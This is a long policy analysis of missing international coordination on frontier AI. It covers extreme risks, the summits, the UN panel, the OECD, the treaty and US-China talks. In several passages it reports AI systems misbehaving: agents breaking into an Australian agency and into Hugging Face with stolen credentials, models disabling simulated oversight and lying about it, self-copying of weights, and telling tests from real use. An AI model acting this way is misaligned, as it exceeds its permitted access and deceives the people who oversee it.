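# Where international coordination on frontier AI is missing, and which gaps matter most for extreme risks

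## What is a coordination gap, and which AI risks count as extreme?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability at the time, so the boundary moves as models improve. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer scientific questions and summarise documents. When connected to tools, it can also carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and people then call it an agent. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines the frontier by capability and sets no minimum size or amount of computing power.

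Few companies can afford to build such a model. By the end of 2025, developing a leading one from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review for which more than 30 countries and international bodies nominated advisers. Most of the companies are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta) or Chinese (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI), and they have users worldwide.

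The rules, by contrast, are national or regional. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, July 2026, first published in Forbes) surveys them. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the most capable models. South Korea and Brazil have passed their own laws. California and New York require developers to report serious incidents, and a Chinese standards committee has drawn up a separate tier for advanced systems. In June, the US federal government settled for a voluntary scheme in which developers give it up to 30 days of access to a model before release.

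None of this protects a country from models that others build or run elsewhere. If one company's filters stop someone who wants help with an attack, he can try another company or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can copy, run and modify. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers with a capable open-weight model can work entirely offline, where no provider sees them. Sometimes there is no human attacker. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*, Australia's prime minister announced in September 2026 that a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked into an Australian government agency in June. Rules for Australian developers would not have applied to that agent.

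A coordination gap exists where one actor's safeguard fails, or is never adopted, because no matching obligation binds other actors. A safeguard can fail this way when an attacker switches to a model that lacks it. Cases where a safeguard is never adopted are harder to observe because there is no failure to examine. For example, a company that would like to spend three more months on safeguards may decide against it because a competitor will not wait. Bengio and colleagues write that this pressure may lead companies to invest less in safeguards that are costly or slow to develop. A difference between two countries' rules is not enough to create a coordination gap. Two governments can, for example, disagree completely about copyright without either one weakening the other's defences against a pandemic.

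### Which risks are extreme

An extreme risk is a risk of mass casualties or of irreversible loss of human control. Mass casualties count even if society can recover from them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) considers only outcomes without recovery: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment. It argues that evidence of severe disruption is weak evidence for any of these, because each further step (the harm spreads, intervention fails, recovery fails) needs its own argument. This caution applies much more to loss of control than to mass casualties.

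In July 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, published a report that compares governments' views of extreme AI risks and proposes a global compact. An article about the report from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy lists four dangers: cyber escalation, in which attackers use models against critical infrastructure or to probe nuclear command systems; biological and chemical "uplift", meaning help to a would-be weapon maker; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and loss of control over highly autonomous systems. ICT4Peace's launch note, *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China*, lists the same four as categories of risk, but it names only two "ultimate dangers" that the compact should prevent: that AI helps someone acquire weapons of mass destruction, and that people permanently lose control of AI.

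The two lists are compatible if the four items are read as kinds of activity and the two as outcomes. Biological and chemical uplift leads directly to the first outcome, and loss of control is on both lists. Cyberattacks are not a separate item on the shorter list, but they can still lead to very serious harm. In its fuller account of the report, ICT4Peace singles out AI in nuclear early-warning and decision systems, where shorter decision times could raise the risk of a catastrophic miscalculation. An attack that cuts off power or water to a large population could also kill many people. Attacks on critical infrastructure therefore belong among the extreme risks, alongside biological or chemical weapons and loss of control, but ordinary computer crime does not.

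The last of the four risks is persuasion. The Geneva article calls loss of control the most debated of the four, which is true of whether it will happen, but hardly anyone doubts that an irreversible loss of control would be extreme. Persuasion plainly happens already, and the dispute is over whether it counts as an extreme risk. ICT4Peace names damage to democratic processes, public information and social trust. These harms are serious, but they are neither mass deaths nor obviously irreversible, and Zeng and colleagues likewise put "information integrity" in a different category from catastrophic risk. Researchers also disagree about where legitimate influence stops and manipulation starts, and governments with different ideas of free speech are unlikely to agree either. The best argument for including persuasion is that it may be a means to something worse, since Bengio and colleagues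 list it among the capabilities that could help an AI system escape control.

### What the evidence supports

The *International AI Safety Report* covers research from before December 2025, which matters because some of its findings did not last the year.

There is strong evidence that AI models have knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons, but little evidence about whether they would help someone make one in practice. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. They also cite an uplift study, which compares people who have a model with people who have only the internet. It found that models without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier uplift studies had found little or no effect, but they used small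 samples and weaker models. During 2025, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. It remains uncertain whether a novice could obtain the equipment and regulated materials and carry out the procedures, and the law forbids the most direct experiments. Some researchers worry as much about specialised biological AI tools as about chatbots. A survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

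The record has changed most for cyberattacks. In a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues still wrote that no one had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. In July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation took uninstructed actions on the internet and used stolen or compromised credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It is still an inference that such intrusions could cause mass casualties, because this one did not target a power grid or a water supply.

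Many experiments have tested whether AI can persuade people. The largest in the review, with 76,977 participants, found that AI systems shifted people's stated agreement on policy issues by about 12 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) seems to add about 1.8 points. There is much less sign of an effect outside the laboratory. Only around 1% of the content that social media platforms flag as misleading counts as AI-generated, and AI companies that investigated influence operations found little sign that people shared the material widely. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it. None of this evidence shows how AI persuasion could lead to mass casualties.

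The evidence is hardest to interpret for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: a system capable enough to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capability. Their evidence came from laboratory tests, where models told to reach a goal at all costs had disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. In one study, a model copied what appeared to be its own weights to a new server. Experts disagreed widely about the risk, largely because they had different expectations of where the technology is going. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* distinguishes people who see AI as a "normal technology", powerful but manageable, from those who expect it to become an autonomous power, and only the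 second group treats loss of control as a central concern.

Yoshua Bengio, who chaired that review, also co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI. In July he said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities grow (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). In September, after the Hugging Face breach, he said that all three conditions had come together over the summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

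How much this changes depends on how loss of control is defined. According to Hindustan Times, the UN panel defines it as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The earlier review used the term only for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The July breach is evidence of loss of control only in the panel's sense, because people did stop it. The panel replies that eventually stopping it does not guarantee that people can keep agents under control. That seems right, but it is an argument about future cases, and no one has yet observed an irreversible loss of control.

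### Where safeguards come undone

The Federation of American Scientists treats risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, and counts weak governance among the vulnerabilities. A coordination gap is one such vulnerability. It can occur at any of seven stages in a model's life: chips, training, use inside the company, testing, release, incident, and response.

Building frontier AI requires very large numbers of specialised chips. A government can slow down a buyer it distrusts by refusing to sell it these chips, but only while no one else sells them to the buyer or rents it equivalent computing power.

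During training, a developer can leave out data on pathogens, for example, but a competitor that keeps the data in makes the dangerous knowledge available anyway. A developer could also stop training until it understands its model better. The second half of the definition applies here, because a company that stops while its rivals carry on loses its lead, and it may decide in advance not to stop for that reason.

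The company then uses its new model internally before release, to write code and assist research, and evaluates it. Outsiders easily overlook this stage. The Hugging Face breach happened during it, and one of the models involved had not been released, so a rule that takes effect at release would have come too late. Hugging Face was the victim of another company's test, and the only safeguard it controlled was its own security.

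Testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities before its public release. Either the developer or a safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, does this. Tests have become less reliable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Without coordination, a developer can reach the market earlier by skipping the hard tests or choosing a lenient tester. Customers abroad may have no way to tell a demanding test from an easy one.

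A government can still try to limit who gets access to a model at release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first previewed GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess it. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of their cyber capabilities. Such delays give defenders time to prepare, but only until a comparable model is available elsewhere. If another developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, the delay ends permanently, because no one can recall them. A rival can also train its own model on a restricted model's outputs (distillation), copying some of its abilities without its safeguards.

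When something goes wrong, other companies and governments need to hear about it from the developer so they can guard against the same weakness. Zeng and colleagues examined 24 countries, using information up to 31 August 2026, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

The last stage is the response, when somebody has to shut the system down, cut off its access and warn whoever may be affected next. When copies run in several countries, one operator who refuses to act can let the problem continue. The United States and China announced a communication channel for AI incidents in September, according to the Center for AI Safety. Such a channel lets one government warn the other, which then decides for itself whether to stop anything.

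### Five tests for an arrangement

Governments and companies have many ideas for closing gaps of this kind, from hotlines to treaties. Five questions sort them fairly well:

1. Does the arrangement cover the actors who matter?
2. Does it bind them?
3. Can others check that they comply?
4. Does a breach have consequences?
5. Does the arrangement act fast enough?

Which actors matter depends on the stage. During training, they are perhaps a dozen companies and the governments with authority over them. After an open-weight release, they include anyone with suitable hardware.

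Civil aviation shows how the tests work. It does very well on coverage, because almost every state belongs to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency established by the 1944 Chicago Convention. It does somewhat less well on bindingness, because a state that departs from an ICAO standard has to notify the organisation but does not have to comply. It does well on checking, because ICAO audits how each government supervises its airlines. ICAO cannot fine anyone, so the consequences come from other states, which can close their airspace to carriers they consider unsafe. The European Union, for example, publishes a list of the airlines it bans, and being on it is expensive for an airline.

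How quickly regulators responded to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes depends on which crash one counts from. The first was in Indonesia in October 2018 and the second in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. China grounded the type the day after the second crash and the United States on 13 March, more than four months after the first. The two crashes killed 346 people. Aviation became safe largely by learning from accidents. Founding Fuel's *Why AI needs a new safety architecture* points out that some AI failures may be too consequential to allow a second chance. An arrangement against extreme risks would have to work before the first disaster, and therefore on incomplete evidence. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns in its *Preliminary Report* that governments that wait for clear evidence may find they have waited too long.

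## What do today's diplomatic forums cover, and what do they leave out?

No organisation does for frontier AI what ICAO does for aviation. Governments discuss frontier AI at a series of summits, at the United Nations, in groups such as the G7 and the G20, under one treaty and, in 2026, in meetings between the American and Chinese presidents. Most of these forums have produced a text, and the texts show how much of the work concerns mass casualties or loss of control and how much concerns other subjects, such as jobs, investment or access for poorer countries.

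### The summits, from Bletchley to Delhi

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether or not anyone intended it. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they also mentioned the problem of controlling a system whose behaviour departs from human intent. The United States and China both signed, and no later summit declaration that both signed is as direct about extreme risk. But the signatories promised only to study the risks together, make policy at home and meet again.

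At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments came closer to a standard that a company could measure a model against. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and they wanted to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. Their examples included models that meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. China took part but did not sign. Sixteen companies separately promised to set their own thresholds.

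The Paris summit in February 2025 produced no shared thresholds. The French government, which hosted it, renamed it the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda to employment, energy use and AI in the public interest. About sixty countries, including China, signed the closing statement. They did little more about the dangers of frontier models than praise the two earlier summits, note the voluntary commitments companies had made there, and promise to keep working on information integrity and transparency. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity.

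The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris against paralysing AI with regulation (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with the harder questions of national security. A text that said more about extreme risk might have persuaded Britain to sign, but certainly not the Trump administration.

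The fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, was held in Delhi in February 2026. This time the United States and Britain were both among the 86 countries that signed the declaration, as was China. The signatories called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and listed voluntary initiatives, most of them about spreading the benefits through shared resources, scientific cooperation and training for workers. Companies also made new voluntary commitments to publish data about how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government could still sign the declaration because it included no global governance measures.

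The list of signatories grew as the extreme-risk content shrank. This is probably partly because the hosts weakened the text to gain signatures, but the American government also changed between Seoul and Paris, and the hosts had their own priorities. India, for example, speaks for many countries that use frontier models but do not build them, so it had good reason to care more about access than about thresholds. Both the United States and China signed a text on catastrophic risk in 2023, so such an agreement is possible. The series continues in Geneva in 2027, with Switzerland as host.

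The governments at Bletchley commissioned the review that became the *International AI Safety Report*, which has continued through all the summits' changes of name. Bengio and his co-authors have published a new edition for each summit since, so ministers arrive with an up-to-date account of biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but they are not obliged to respond to it.

### The United Nations: a panel and a conversation

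In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual meeting on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They write an annual report that must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. Governments discuss that report and compare what they are doing at the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which companies and civil society also attend. The resolution scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

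As in climate policy, a scientific panel assesses the evidence and governments meet separately, but for AI there is no negotiation for the panel to inform. Under the resolution, the Dialogue leads only to a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. The main product of July 2026 was the panel's preliminary report, in which the panel defined loss of control broadly and warned governments not to wait for clear evidence. The report addresses extreme risk more fully than the Paris or Delhi summits did, and nearly every country helped create the panel that wrote it.

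When the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. American opposition matters because most of the leading developers are American, and the panel has no power to demand anything from a developer. It works from published research and whatever companies choose to hand over.

The General Assembly also limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI. This was presumably necessary for agreement, since few military powers want a UN panel examining their weapons, but it leaves out some of the most dangerous uses. The panel's remit excludes AI in nuclear early warning and armed forces' own offensive hacking, even when that hacking relies on a general-purpose model that a company also sells to the public.

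### Self-reporting through the G7 and the OECD

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has the most detailed text on frontier developers, a voluntary code of conduct published in October 2023 under Japan's presidency. In it, the G7 governments asked developers to look for specific dangers before and after release: lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The code covers all three extreme risks more concretely than the Bletchley Declaration does.

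The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, runs the reporting. Since February 2025, developers have been able to fill in a standard questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks, secure their models and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations did so in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but no Chinese developers.

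Published answers let customers and researchers compare what companies claim to do about the same danger, and they make it awkward for a company to quietly drop a procedure it has described. But the companies write the answers themselves, and the OECD does not audit them. Participation is also voluntary, and the developers that decline are likely to be the ones whose practices other countries most need to know about.

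### A binding treaty with large exemptions

The only treaty in this field comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed, as did the United States under President Biden, but China has not. The convention's terms bind a state only once it has ratified as well as signed.

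States that do so must ensure that AI systems are assessed for risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that people who are harmed have a remedy. They must also consider whether to impose a moratorium or ban on some uses. A government could interpret these duties as covering mass-casualty risks, since the right to life is a human right, but the drafters had harms such as discrimination and surveillance in mind.

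Four provisions limit what the convention can do about extreme risk:

- A state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law and its democratic institutions.
- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is outside it too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
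- For private companies, each state chooses whether to apply the convention's own obligations or to take other measures that serve the same purpose.

The national-security exemption has attracted the most criticism, and with reason, since the convention does not apply to a security service that builds a tool for attacking power grids. But the research exemption may matter just as much for loss of control. The Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model, would be a hard case. One lawyer could argue that the convention covers a test with internet access because the test might interfere with people's rights, while another could argue that a break-in at a software company is a crime and has little to do with human rights. A convention written with frontier developers in mind would settle the question explicitly.

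### Rival clubs, and the G20

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with its headquarters in the city, and warned that AI might become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These countries want access to models and computing power, and China is offering to help. Whether the proposed organisation would do anything about dangerous capabilities depends on rules that its members would still have to write. Without the United States, it would lack authority over most of the leading developers.

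The United States has formed groupings too. On 15 November 2026 it and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, signed a declaration on secure technology supply chains under an initiative called Pax Silica. The next day, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether this would affect the coming meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. Spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Jiemian (界面).

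Both countries sit in the G20, which brings together 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. The United States holds the presidency for 2026 and has used it to oppose new institutions. Before a ministerial meeting in North Carolina in September, a White House official said that members should not establish new bodies to oversee AI. Stan observes that this was an argument about procedure. The United States proposed no alternative rules and asked other members not to create any body that could write them. Canada signalled that it would oppose this position and argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

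On 2 September, the ministers reached consensus on the "Carolina principles for emerging technology", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Under the principles, governments should pay for basic research, help bring discoveries to market and encourage people to adopt new technology. They should use existing sector rules where appropriate and write new ones only for "novel considerations". IANS mentions no pledge against new oversight bodies, so Washington may not have got everything it asked for, but the preference for existing sector rules is consistent with its request.

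Kratsios gave commercial drones as an example of a technology that needed new rules, because existing aviation rules did not allow for large-scale deliveries. One could make the same case more strongly for frontier models. Drones already had an aviation regulator, but no existing sector's regulator covers a general-purpose model that can both troubleshoot a virology protocol and break into a website. A government that wanted to act against extreme risks could therefore cite the principles, though their American sponsors hardly meant them that way.

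The G20 cannot compel its members, but Stan argues that its language still matters because governments refer to it when they act at home, and because an agreed sentence against international oversight would be harder to undo than a speech. Stan also notes that in the same week as the North Carolina meeting, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The G20 set up that board after the 2008 financial crisis because national regulators had missed a danger that crossed borders.

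As of the start of December, G20 leaders were due to meet in Miami later that month. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* previews a summit about growth, deregulation, energy and innovation, after the American presidency cut 16 working groups down to four tracks. AI is on the agenda as a technology to promote. The private meeting that Trump and Xi expect to hold in Miami, their fourth of 2026, may be more interesting than the summit itself.

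### Washington and Beijing: two accounts of September

Trump and Xi first discussed AI in 2026 during Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, where they agreed to launch talks between their governments. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that these would be the first talks on AI under the Trump administration. Officials had met once under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would deliver. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was more hopeful, crediting the meeting with a more pragmatic treatment of AI.

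The US-China AI talks took place in September, a few days before Xi's return visit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called them "candid, in-depth and constructive" and described them as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. This may explain why Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became the main US official speaking publicly about AI risk, and even about military AI.

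After Xi's visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, each government published a list of results, and the two lists match closely on AI. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. The seventh of eight items on the Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with the same purpose. Both lists also mention a channel for reporting AI incidents and a further exchange in or by November.

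The plainest difference is in what each side calls AI. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI in general and does not imply a system that surpasses people. Trump prefers it because, he says, "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term. Beijing kept writing "AI", and a Chinese spokesperson said that China valued the American position and respected the wording the United States had adopted, according to *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. China was politely declining to agree. The disagreement is harmless in itself, but it shows that the White House will readily announce a shared position that the other side has not fully accepted.

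The two sides differed more on the purpose of the talks. Xi spoke of always keeping AI under human control and, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, of working together against misuse, with each country drawing on the other's strengths rather than guarding against them. Trump gave two incompatible accounts of China's position. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that he wrote before the summit that both he and China wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". Afterwards, according to Al Bayan, he told journalists that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead.

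Chinese state media and commentators gave the reverse of the second account. According to Asia Times, they said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. The public in each country thus heard that the other country needed the dialogue more. A government that has presented talks this way will find it harder to explain a concession later.

CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, a report from the news agency AFP, judged the visit to be more pomp than substance. That is fair for AI, but the two countries that matter most had no standing dialogue before September, and one is worth having even with an empty agenda.

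### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said that in the next round the two sides should exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would have been real progress, because testers in the two countries could learn from each other how to look for dangerous abilities without revealing much about the models.

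It is unclear whether that exchange took place. The Korea Times had already noted that the November date seemed to refer to the presidents' own meeting at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) mentions no session on testing methods. According to the article, Xi urged the two countries to strengthen communication on AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. It attributes no view on AI to Trump.

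That same day, Trump publicly told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" and would not allow it, according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. He said the technology was "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' positions in its headline, and that day's evidence supports the contrast.

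But a day later, back at the White House on 20 November, Trump told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, presents this as a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. It links the announcement to a run of technology outages in the United States, after which Trump had replaced the White House cyber director. Nobody has announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply in each country.

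Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention guardrails. This is weak evidence against an agreement on them, because Xinhua published the account on 19 November, before Trump had spoken, and Xi's call for "coordination" against safety risks is compatible with guardrails. But the account does say that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, and AI guardrails would naturally have appeared there if they had been agreed at the same meeting. The cautious reading is that the presidents agreed in general terms that some limits would be good, and that Trump called these limits "guardrails".

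The guardrails are only partly consistent with Trump's speech at APEC. He objects to "globalist" regulation, but an arrangement between two presidents involves no international body and no vote by other countries. On this reading, he would accept limits if he and Xi set them. His objection to attempts to "control" AI is harder to reconcile with guardrails, since any guardrail controls AI in some way. American officials also have to reconcile guardrails with their main argument about China. In the interview in which he praised the Shenzhen talks, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. If the lead is the defence, any guardrail that slows American laboratories weakens it, so the United States will accept only guardrails that have very little effect on its lead.

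A two-country arrangement would still have advantages. The American and Chinese governments have authority over nearly all the leading developers, and two parties can settle things that 86 cannot. But other countries, such as Britain, India and Brazil, would be affected without having any say in which dangers the two governments addressed, or any right to know whether they were keeping their commitments.

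### Humans in military decisions

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had also agreed in Shenzhen on human involvement in military uses of AI, and he listed this among the major achievements of the trip. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, and Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention military AI.

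The wording therefore has to come from Bessent, who gave more than one version. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

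These are different commitments. The first covers every decision, down to the choice of a single target. Under the last, a person has to approve the start of an operation, but software could then choose the targets. Nobody has defined "major", so it is unclear whether a cyberattack on a power grid would qualify. "Involved" is just as vague. It could mean a commander who decides, a commander who can veto, or an officer who watches a screen.

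Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, raised a related problem in VOA's report. Unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on AI recommendations. The agreement would still hold on paper because a person would be present. Liao also noted that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than an adversary. Real human review takes time, so a state that carried it out would give up some of the speed it wanted from AI. He added that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, and that governments should develop them before they pay "a terrible price".

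In an earlier agreement, reached in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement covered much less than the new understanding, but it dealt with the most dangerous decision, and both governments put it in their written accounts, so each could later hold the other to the same sentence. In February 2026, the United States and China did not join a written declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, where 35 of the 85 countries present affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Nine months later the two countries had apparently agreed on something similar, but without a document recording it.

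Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* at the end of November. Monitoring would be very hard even with goodwill on both sides. An inspector could not tell from a missile launcher's hardware whether a person or a program had picked the target, and no army will open its command software to its main rival. More modest arrangements seem more feasible. In September, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum is not specifically about AI, but a reliable line between commanders would help if an automated system did something neither side had ordered.

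### The forums against the five tests

No AI forum certifies that a developer or a country has failed to meet a standard. Members therefore have no grounds for excluding a foreign model comparable to those on which states close their airspace to an unsafe airline. A government can still keep a foreign model out of its own market, but it has to act under its own law and on its own evidence.

| Forum | Does it cover the actors who matter? | Does it bind them? | Can others check? | Does a breach have consequences? | Is it fast enough? |
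|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Most relevant governments attend; signatories vary | No | No | Criticism only | No: roughly one meeting a year |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Nearly all states, but the US opposes the panel; no military AI | No | The panel cannot demand evidence from developers | None | No: one report and one meeting a year |
| G7 code and OECD reporting | Volunteers only; no Chinese developer in the first round | No | Companies publish their answers; the OECD does not audit them | Loss of reputation | No: periodic reports |
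| Council of Europe convention | China has not signed; exemptions for security, defence and most research | Yes, after ratification | Partly: states report to each other | No penalties between states | No |
| China's proposed organisation | Mainly the Global South so far; not the US | Rules not yet public | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| G20 Carolina principles | Both the US and China, but no duties for developers | No | No | None | No |
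| US–China dialogue | The two most important governments and nobody else | No | No | None | Possibly, if the incident channel works |
| US–China military understanding | Both governments; vague on which decisions | Unwritten | No method announced | None announced | Unknown |
| US–China joint guardrails | Potentially most leading developers, through their governments | Not yet: no text | Unknown | Unknown | No timetable |

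## Do countries and companies agree on which models are dangerous?

The ministers who met in Seoul in 2024 wanted shared thresholds for dangerous models, but no forum has produced them. Legislatures and companies have set their own instead. Most of the laws start from training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), while most company policies start from capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they require stronger safeguards. A model can therefore count as dangerous in one country or company but not in another.

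### Five legal triggers

| Rule | Compute figure | Other conditions | Main duties | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | The provider can contest the label; the Commission can add smaller models | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, keep it secure | Binding; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Full duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents | Binding; up to $1 million per violation |
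| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Same revenue test; the model must have a link to New York | As in California, plus faster incident reports and a disclosure statement | Binding from January 2027; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea's AI Framework Act (or AI Basic Act) | At least 10²⁶ | State-of-the-art technology and potential for broad impact | Manage risks, prepare for incidents, send documents to the ministry | Binding; fines of up to 30 million won |
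| China's TC260 Framework 2.0 | None in detailed summaries | Level of intelligence, type of use, scale of use | Recommended measures only | Not binding |

As of July 2026, EU law said a model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumed that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them (European Commission, *Article 51*). The provider of a model above that threshold has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The provider can contest the label, but Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that it must base its case on what the model can do. Unlike California's regulators, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the EU's scientific panel.

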